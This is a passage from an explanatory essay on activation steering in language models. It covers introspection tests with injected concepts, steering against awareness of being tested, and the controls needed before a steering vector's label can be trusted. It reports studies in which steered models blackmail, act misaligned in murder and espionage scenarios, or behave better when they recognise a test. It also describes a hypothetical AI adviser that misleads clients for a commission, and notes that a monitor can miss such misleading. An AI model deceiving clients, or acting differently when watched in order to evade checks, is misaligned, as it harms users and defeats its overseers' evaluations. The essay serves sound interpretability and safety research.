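| Weaken a trained denial of consciousness | It should have little effect in an otherwise similar model that never had this training |
| Favour the answer "yes" | It should also increase "yes" answers to "Do you lack all subjective experience?" |

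Berg and colleagues tested a broad version of the third explanation, that suppressing the features undoes safety training in general. If it did, the model should have produced more violent, sexual or otherwise objectionable text, but it didn't. The average toxicity score was 1.00 out of 5 with the features suppressed and 2.05 with them amplified, and the scores in the other categories differed less. This counts against a general loss of safety training, but a model could learn to deny consciousness separately from learning to avoid violent text.

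They also argue that if steering had only loosened the model's denial, the effect should have appeared after the other three preparations too. But steering barely changes the probability of answers that start out very unlikely, so the 0% results may show only that the model was more certain in those conditions. For the same reason, those results are weaker evidence against a bias towards "yes".

Some of the answers fit poorly with the honesty explanation. With the features amplified, one reply was "I am denying awareness because I was trained to do so", an odd admission from a deceptive model. Other replies described the model as simulating responses or maintaining an illusion of awareness. Perhaps amplification makes pretence a more likely topic, and a model writing about its own pretence then denies real experience. If so, amplification should also bring up pretence in answers to questions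 unrelated to the model.

One feature is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", yet amplifying it made the model less likely to claim consciousness. A model concealing that it is artificial should claim more human qualities. The label may describe when the feature is active but not what amplifying it does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) raises this possibility in its title, which contrasts an "activation regime" with a "causal axis".

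Berg and colleagues also mention that a model could imitate the many first-person descriptions of experience in its training data without representing this as role-play. Their features might not detect such imitation, and suppressing role-play features wouldn't stop it. The resulting claim would be neither a lie nor a report of experience.

### Asking a model about a concept placed in its activations

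In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025), Jack Lindsey told Claude models that researchers can inject "thoughts" into their activations, steered them with a vector for a word such as "bread", and asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. The answers are easier to check than a model's claim to be conscious, for which there is no agreed measurement.

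Each vector was the model's activations for a single word minus the average of its activations for other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. The commercial models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

Lindsey lists four requirements for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through words the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it has the state. The prompt therefore asks first whether there is an injected thought, because answering "yes" takes more than an impulse to name the injected concept, such as "bread". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show that the model meets this fourth requirement.

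The accuracy test assumes that the vector represents the concept in its label. Suppose a "bread" vector mainly represents kitchens. A model that reports a thought about kitchens would be right about its state, but the test would count its answer as wrong. A model that says "bread" only because the vector makes that word more likely would pass. A correct answer therefore isn't independent proof of what the vector represents. Lindsey accepts that the vectors may have other meanings for the model.

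Whether the model detects a vector depends less on the vector's label. The model detected no random vectors until they were about as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it detected only 9 in 100. Reversed concept vectors were about as detectable as the originals at a suitable strength, although nobody knows what a reversed "bread" vector should mean. The concept vectors didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the detections don't seem to come from a general bias towards agreeing.

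Steering can also make a self-report false without deception. Lindsey wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's previous reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, Claude more often said the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting it after the reply had no similar effect. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge what it intended, and editing them can make it give a false answer with no stored evidence that the answer is wrong.

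### Recognising the injection or saying the word

Steering with a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to output "bread" even if it hasn't detected the injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether this explains why models sometimes name the injected concept correctly. They injected vectors for 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, 4% to 54% of Qwen's coherent responses reported an injection, but at most 14% named the right concept.

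Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could tell roughly which concept had been injected, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

Lederman and Mahowald then stopped steering before the model began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but when the injection was at later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. The models therefore seem to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was, and continued steering pushes some guesses towards the right word. On this account, the models name the right concept mostly because steering controls their output, and only the detection is introspective.

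Their controls also limit what the detection result shows. At many layers, steering made Qwen just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, in 29% of coherent responses it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen still claimed to have injected thoughts of its own more often than it made these other claims at that layer, which is why Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains.

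*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about whether a model can identify an injected concept. The Qwen model it studied usually denied an injection, although its intermediate layers contained a clear signal of one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The mutual information between the injected concept and the concept recovered from the model rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.17 bits, so the model's responses carried about a third of the possible information.

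This rules out the possibility that the model is responding only to noise. Lederman and Mahowald object that it doesn't distinguish recognizing the injected concept from the ordinary effect of steering, which also makes that concept more probable. Information about the concept can remain in the model's stored activations even if the model doesn't use it to answer a question about itself.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also question the detection result. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often called these trials injections. When the models could also choose "a change to the text", neither reliably told the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect anything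 odd, including odd input, without monitoring their own states.

A model might detect an internal disturbance without identifying its source, much as a person can feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is illness or a drug. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process directed at the model's own computation. They consider *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) a first step because it traced anomaly detection inside Gemma. In that work, a learned vector raised detection reports by about 75% while leaving most of the underlying computation intact. How often a model reports an injection therefore depends partly on its tendency to report what it detects.

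In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report injected steering vectors and tested them on new concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms on trials without an injection. Each vector was injected at a single token, so naming the concept didn't rely on steering throughout the answer. Models can therefore learn to report the content of an injection, even if untrained models mostly guess. But a trained model detected almost none of the vectors that pointed in very different directions from those in training. It had learned to recognise certain kinds of injection rather than to inspect its activations in general.

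### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

Safety researchers also use steering to try to stop models from recognising safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. If steering can remove that awareness, the test may be more informative.

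A model may behave better in a test without trying to deceive anyone. People walk calmly during a fire drill because they know there is no fire, and they aren't trying to mislead whoever is timing them. To show deception, researchers would have to show that the model aims to affect what its evaluators believe, but steering test awareness changes only what the model represents about its situation.

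When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it steered the model against awareness of being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this made the model mention testing less often and sometimes increased its misaligned behaviour. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later essay, gives a misalignment rate of 0% without steering and 8% with it.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced remarks about testing. Anthropic also tried random vectors, which had much smaller effects on both.

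Vectors made from unrelated sentences are a stricter control. The Model Transparency Team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the approach on the open model GLM-5, using a test in which the model has an opportunity to commit blackmail. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that a vector contrasting a book on the top shelf with one on the bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for test awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and many remarks about being tested.

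The two sets of controls may give different results because a random direction mostly misses the few directions that later layers respond to, whereas the difference between two real sentences is more likely to include some of them. So a larger effect than random vectors produce isn't enough to justify the label "test awareness". *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls researchers need before they attribute an effect to a labelled direction.

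Test awareness may still affect blackmail despite the bookshelf result. Remarks about testing rose as blackmail disappeared, so the bookshelf vector may have changed test awareness despite its label. It may also have changed something else that affects both. According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour during tests, but wants more evidence before relying on the method.

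A model can act on its awareness of being tested without mentioning it, so its remarks are an incomplete measure of that awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models made almost no remarks about being tested in blackmail-style tests. Researchers can also study models trained to reveal their awareness in another way. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, only when it is being evaluated. Steering suppressed the model's awareness of evaluation and made it act as if it were in ordinary use.

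*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar marker. Without steering, the marker appeared in 98.1% of answers to benchmark questions and 4.4% of answers to ordinary chat prompts. Researchers can therefore check whether a vector makes the marker more or less frequent, as intended, even if the model doesn't mention a test. They know what they trained the model to do, but a model that learned to recognise tests without such training may represent tests differently.

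Even a vector that does concern testing can combine several ideas. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that steering an open model towards expecting an automated grader, and away from expecting a human one, made it more misaligned in two scenarios, involving murder and corporate espionage. In a comment on the post, a reader tried to separate who does the grading from what the grader looks for, and measured traits with questionnaire-style scores:

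| Steering | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 34 | 19 |
| Original vector | 62 | 34 | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 68 | 44 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Random vector | 78 | 31 | 24 |

Steering with the evaluator vector more than doubled the power-seeking score, while steering with the criterion vector lowered it. The reader called the work rushed, and each vector has only one score, measured at one steering strength. But if the results hold up, steering towards "automated grader" is an ambiguous manipulation, because its effect on power-seeking depends on how much it shifts the evaluator and how much it shifts the criterion. Setting someone's total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way, since the effect on health depends on the mix of LDL and HDL.

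*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness. This significantly affected their safety-related behaviour, but the effects varied between models. An auditor therefore can't assume that suppressing test awareness will reveal worse behaviour, or that a small effect in one model will be small in another.

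Audits of this kind usually assume that the model can't detect steering. Rivera and Africa show that models can be trained to detect it. But their trained models were no better at resisting it. Vectors that promoted wrong answers to factual questions succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often in the trained models than in the originals, partly because the trained models stayed fluent at strengths that made the originals incoherent. A model could therefore correctly report that it was being steered and still give the answer that the steering favoured.

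## Which further tests would support the stronger claims?

A steering result supports a stronger claim only when further experiments have ruled out other explanations of why the edit worked. Each claim has its own rival explanations, so each needs its own tests:

| Claim | Tests | What passing would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Random vectors of equal size; vectors for similar and unrelated concepts | Any edit of that size, or any contrast between real texts, would have had the same effect |
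| Mediation | Edits within the natural range; interchange interventions; holding the direction fixed while a natural trigger varies | The edit works only through states or pathways that the unedited model doesn't use |
| Representation | Transfer to new contexts; agreement between independently built vectors; predictable errors when the signal is wrong | The direction carries an answer format, a word or something else that accompanies the concept |
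| Attitude | Situations in which the attitude would lead to different actions | A habit, a role or an instruction produces the behaviour |

In an invented example, an AI adviser recommends investment funds, and one fund pays a commission to the company that runs the adviser. Researchers collect pairs of replies that contain the same false statement about that fund's fees. In one reply the adviser is trying to fool a client, and in the other it is writing a sample of misleading sales talk at the client's request. The statement and the adviser's knowledge are the same in both, so the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of reply may capture an aim to mislead. Adding this "intends to mislead" vector raises the share of replies that misstate the fees from 5% to 40%.

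### Would other vectors have the same effect?

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. Comparing the steered model only with the unsteered one can mislead, because random vectors sometimes have effects too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered a measure of "social" story events by 6.6 percentage points. Relative to no steering, the vector under test raised this measure by about 17 points and its reverse lowered it by about 24. Relative to the random direction, the vector raised it by 24 points and its reverse lowered it by 18, so the choice of baseline changes which of the two appears to have the larger effect. A single random direction is also a poor baseline, so researchers should try many.

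*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared real steering vectors with three kinds of control on four models and seven behaviours. The first kind were random vectors of the same length as the real one. Raj computed the second kind from the real contrast set after swapping the two texts in about half the pairs. The third kind were random vectors scaled until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. Raj fixed every layer and strength before the final test. On new questions, the real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, while the shifts from all three kinds of control stayed near zero.

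Controls made by swapping pairs can end up too similar to the real steering vector. *SteerCheck* found that about a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For example, if four pairs each differ by (0, 2), the steering vector is (0, 2). Reversing one pair gives an average of (0, 1), and rescaling this to the original length gives (0, 2) again. The control is then identical to the steering vector, so comparing the two is uninformative. Random directions have the opposite weakness, since they are almost always nearly perpendicular to the real vector.

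Vectors for similar concepts are a harder test than random vectors. For the adviser, researchers could try the most likely wrong labels, such as "pushy selling", "false statement" and "fiction". If random vectors of the same length also raised the share of false statements to about 40%, the argument would fail, because nothing would connect the effect to this vector in particular. If a "pushy selling" vector had the same effect, the control claim would still hold, but the researchers would need another reason to prefer their label.

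### Does the unedited model use the direction?

To test the mediation claim, the researchers first record how far activations normally vary along the direction and keep their edits within that range. This excludes the most extreme edits, though the resulting state may still be unnatural because ordinary values can occur in unnatural combinations. Then, in an interchange intervention, they take the value along the direction from a conversation in which the adviser stands to earn a commission and put it into an otherwise identical conversation without one. If the direction carries the commission's influence, false statements should become more common.

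The third test starts from a natural trigger. Suppose the commission raises the share of false statements from 5% to 30% in the unedited model. The researchers hold the direction at its usual average and see how much of that increase remains:

| | No commission | Commission | Effect of commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Direction held fixed, if it carries the effect | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
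| Direction held fixed, if it doesn't | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

In the middle row, 20 of the 25 points depended on variation along the direction. This is stronger evidence than a match between natural correlations and steering effects, like the one Sofroniew and colleagues found for 35 emotion vectors, because here the researchers change what the trigger can do.

They hold the direction at its average rather than at zero, and this choice matters. Suppose a network computes y = g × x, where x is 1 if there is a commission and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 on every input. Setting g to 0 makes y equal 0 whatever x is, so the commission loses its effect even though g carries no information about it. Holding g at its average of 1 correctly leaves y unchanged.

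The argument for mediation would fail if the commission kept its full effect while the direction was held fixed and no other part of the model compensated. Compensation needs to be checked because language models, like brains, can have backup mechanisms. *Methods matter*, a guide to temporary and permanent lesions, describes two areas of the primate brain that can each trigger eye movements. Damage to either area alone causes a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one.

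### Finding mediators before steering

Researchers usually build a vector, show that it works, and then ask whether the model uses it. Generative causal mediation reverses this order. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method for choosing which attention heads to edit when a concept affects a whole response and not just one word.

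They start with two prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and collect the model's response to each. They run the model on the prose prompt but replace one attention head's output with its value from the verse prompt. Then they measure how likely the model is to produce the verse response compared with the prose one:

score for a head = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

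Both probabilities come from the edited run. The score estimates the head's indirect effect, the part of the prompt's influence that passes through that head. A full calculation would subtract the same difference for the unedited run, but that value is equal for every head and doesn't affect their ranking. The researchers score every head and steer only the highest-scoring ones.

They tested the method on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: making the model refuse, reducing sycophancy and switching from prose to verse. An answer counted as a success only if a judging model gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The averages below cover many strengths and numbers of heads, including poor choices:

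| How the researchers chose the heads | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Swapping each head's output, as above | 0.40 |
| A faster linear approximation of the swap | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of a probe on each head | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 0.26 |

Choosing heads by swapping in natural values worked better than choosing them by how well a probe could read the concept. Choosing them by setting them to zero did no better than chance, which fits the worry about unnatural values. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of task and model. These tests reused the prompts the researchers had built the vectors from. On other datasets, success fell to 10–30% for sycophancy and ranged from 20% to 80% for the other two tasks.

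The evidence for mediation comes from the swaps rather than the later steering, because steering every head worked equally well for some models and tasks, and steering a random 3% of heads succeeded every time on the sycophancy task. But the swaps identify only what carries the difference between the two prompts. In the sycophancy task, one prompt contained "I love this haiku" and the other "I hate this haiku", so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe the mediator as the user's opinion. Steering towards "hate" produces more criticism, but a model that criticises a poem because it registers that the user dislikes it is still being sycophantic. For the adviser, the prompts would have to differ in whether a false statement could mislead the client, and in as little else as possible.

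### What neuroscience adds

Neuroscientists have already found that precise tools can produce misleading results. Sullivan (2016), in *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, describes experiments by Bence Ölveczky's group on rats that had learned to press a lever twice with a short pause between presses. The rats performed badly when the researchers briefly disrupted part of the motor cortex, whether with a drug or with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. But when the researchers removed the same area and let the rats recover, the rats pressed the lever as well as before. Similarly, temporarily silencing one area in songbirds disrupted a learned song, but destroying that area did not.

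The group proposed that sudden silencing disturbs connected circuits that would otherwise do the job. The drug and the light produced matching results, but they shared this source of error. Similarly, two steering vectors built by different methods may produce matching results because both push the model into a divergent state. Agreement between steering and an interchange intervention is more convincing because those methods are less likely to fail for the same reason.

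A related distinction is between an instructive brain area, which supplies information for a task, and a permissive one, which only has to be active for other areas to work normally. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tested the primary visual cortex of mice that had learned to detect faint patterns. Silencing it on a third of trials badly impaired detection. When the researchers silenced it throughout each session, the mice largely recovered by the first full day, but the impairment came back when occasional silencing resumed. If the area had been permissive, the rest of the brain should have adjusted to its absence and the impairment should not have returned. Quintana and colleagues therefore concluded that mice normally rely on it for information but can switch to other areas.

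In the network that computes g × x, g is permissive and x is instructive. Researchers can tell by swapping each value between inputs, because only swapping x changes the output, and they can't do anything comparable in a mouse. A network's weights also stay the same between runs, so it can't recover or relearn the task as the rats and mice might have. Researchers can record every later activation to look for off-target effects.

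Craver's *To Better Twist the Lion's Tail* lists ten qualities of a good intervention tool. Besides precision, they include selectivity, how finely the tool can set its target, reversibility, and physiological relevance, which is roughly how closely the changes resemble those in a working brain. Craver notes that Woodward's idea of an ideal intervention concerns only precision, and that physiological relevance is largely independent of precision. Steering is extremely precise and completely reversible, but greater precision won't fix its weakness in the equivalent of physiological relevance, which is how closely its changes resemble those in a model running normally.

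### Does the label predict anything new?

A direction that passes the mediation tests carries something the model uses, but it may not be the concept in the label. One test is to change the context while leaving the vector alone. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. The options were always A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector for "expected" should favour whichever letter now means "expected", whereas a vector for the letter C should go on favouring C:

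| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as when building the vectors) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The shifts are changes in the log-likelihood of one answer relative to another, minus the effect of random vectors. With the original letters, the vectors seem to work very well, but the result would be the same whether they followed an answer's meaning or its letter. Reassigning the letters shows that they mostly followed the letter. When the options became X, Y and Z, the vectors still favoured the corresponding letter. On another dataset of moral judgements, they followed the meaning more than the letter, so the test doesn't always count against a vector's concept label.

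Tests that count words have a similar bias. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) judged whether a feature's label was correct by increasing the feature and checking whether the output mentioned its topic, such as coffee or chess, more often. The most successful method defines its features by single words in the model's vocabulary. This is a good test of whether an edit promotes a topic, but a feature for the word "coffee" would pass it as easily as a feature for the drink.

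Agreement between independently built vectors can also support a label, provided that researchers compare the vectors' effects. When Raj steered for one behaviour and measured another, the cosine between the two vectors correlated only weakly with the direction of the effect (0.29) and hardly at all with its size (0.04). For the adviser, a second team could build a vector by comparing conversations about used cars in which the buyer knows about a fault with ones in which the buyer doesn't. If both teams' vectors represent an aim to mislead, each should work on the other team's prompts, and holding the model's activation along one vector fixed should weaken the effect of the natural trigger in the other setting.

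The most demanding test is whether an explanation predicts the model's mistakes. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model refuses requests because they are toxic or because of something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. In the second case, the model should also refuse harmless requests that mention those groups. In the adviser example, researchers could look for conversations in which a human adviser makes an honest error but the model's "intends to mislead" reading is high. The model should then also distrust the adviser's next statement or warn the client about a motive. Correcting the reading should remove these reactions but leave the model able to point out the factual error.

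The representation claim would fail if the vector worked only in conversations about funds, or if correcting a false reading changed how often the model used words like "misleading" without changing its judgement of the adviser. The vector might still be useful for control and might represent something else, but "intends to mislead" would be the wrong name for it.

### Would an intention explain the behaviour better than a habit?

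A model could represent an aim to mislead only in order to understand other people's aims. To show that it has such an aim, researchers need situations in which misleading the client takes different actions:

| Situation | If the adviser intends to mislead | If it has a habit of misstating fees |
|---|---|---|
| The client can't check the fees | States a false fee | States a false fee |
| The client has the fee table open | Steers the conversation away from fees | States a false fee |
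| The client already believes the fund is free | Leaves the mistake alone | States a false fee |
| A true remark would mislead ("There's no joining fee") | Makes the true remark | States a false fee |

If steering produced false statements in all four situations, that would refute the claim about intention, because in three of them a false statement is unnecessary or likely to expose the adviser. If it produced the varied pattern in the middle column, that would rule out a simple habit. The researchers should choose the situations after fixing the vector, so that they can't select a vector that happens to produce the pattern.

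The vector could also produce the varied pattern by making the model play a clever swindler, since the contrast set contained advisers who were trying to fool clients. To test this, researchers could assign the model a different character or tell it explicitly that the company wants clients to understand the fees. If the tactics disappeared when the character changed, the intention would belong to the role and not to the model in general.

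All of this describes a steered model. To say that the unedited model intends to mislead, researchers would have to find the same flexible tactics without steering, for example when there is a commission, and then show that holding the direction fixed disrupts all of them. If that stopped the false statements but not the misleading true remarks, the direction would be part of how the model states falsehoods, but not the source of the common aim.

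### If steering works, are these claims needed?

People who only want control, such as a company that wants friendlier replies and can check them as they come in, don't need these further tests. Some researchers take a similar attitude to interpretability as a whole. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why a team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now judges its work by success on practical test tasks. The team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that in 2024 the team spent months improving sparse autoencoders on technical measures without learning whether they were useful. The team learned more from a practical test. It had expected detectors built from autoencoder features to cope better with new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

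Philosophical work on experimental artefacts also supports part of this view. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes an account by Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen, in which an artefact has a causal part and a practical part. Something in the experiment disrupts the normal link between the data and their target, and whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones make sparkles on an ultrasound image. Someone studying anatomy has to ignore the sparkles, which aren't in the kidney, but a doctor can use them to find stones. Similarly, steering through a dormant pathway misleads someone who wants to know how the unedited model works, but not someone who only wants different output.

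For controlling a model, though, prompting is an alternative to steering, and it also did better in the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues. If control is the only aim, a prompt will often be the better choice. Much of the interest of steering comes from what it might reveal about the model.

The DeepMind essay's main example, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, depends on more than control. The auditors steered against test awareness to learn how Claude would behave if it didn't suspect a test. The 8% misalignment rate under steering measures this only if the edit removed the suspicion and did little else. If the edit itself caused some of the bad behaviour, the figure partly reflects the effects of steering, which won't be present in the model people use.

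Joshi and colleagues objected to the pragmatic view because success on a test task may not carry over to other conditions. One of Raj's experiments illustrates this. Raj chose vectors and strengths using multiple-choice questions, then had the models write freely while a judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour. For sycophancy, steering worked as intended, with scores of 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, the unsteered score was 1.86 and steering in either direction raised it to about 2.08, so using the vector to reduce hallucination would have slightly increased it. A pragmatist can reply that Raj found this by testing, without any theory of concepts. That reply works when the conditions of use can be tested, but safety researchers also worry about situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage, where they have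 to predict the effect of steering from what the vector changes.

The greatest risk is assuming that suppressing a signal has removed a motive. Suppose the company removes the "intends to mislead" direction from every activation at one layer, and the false statements about fees stop. If the direction only helped the adviser state falsehoods, the adviser may now mislead clients with true statements, which a check for false ones won't catch. A monitor that reads the same direction at that layer won't catch them either, because its reading will be zero whatever the adviser does.
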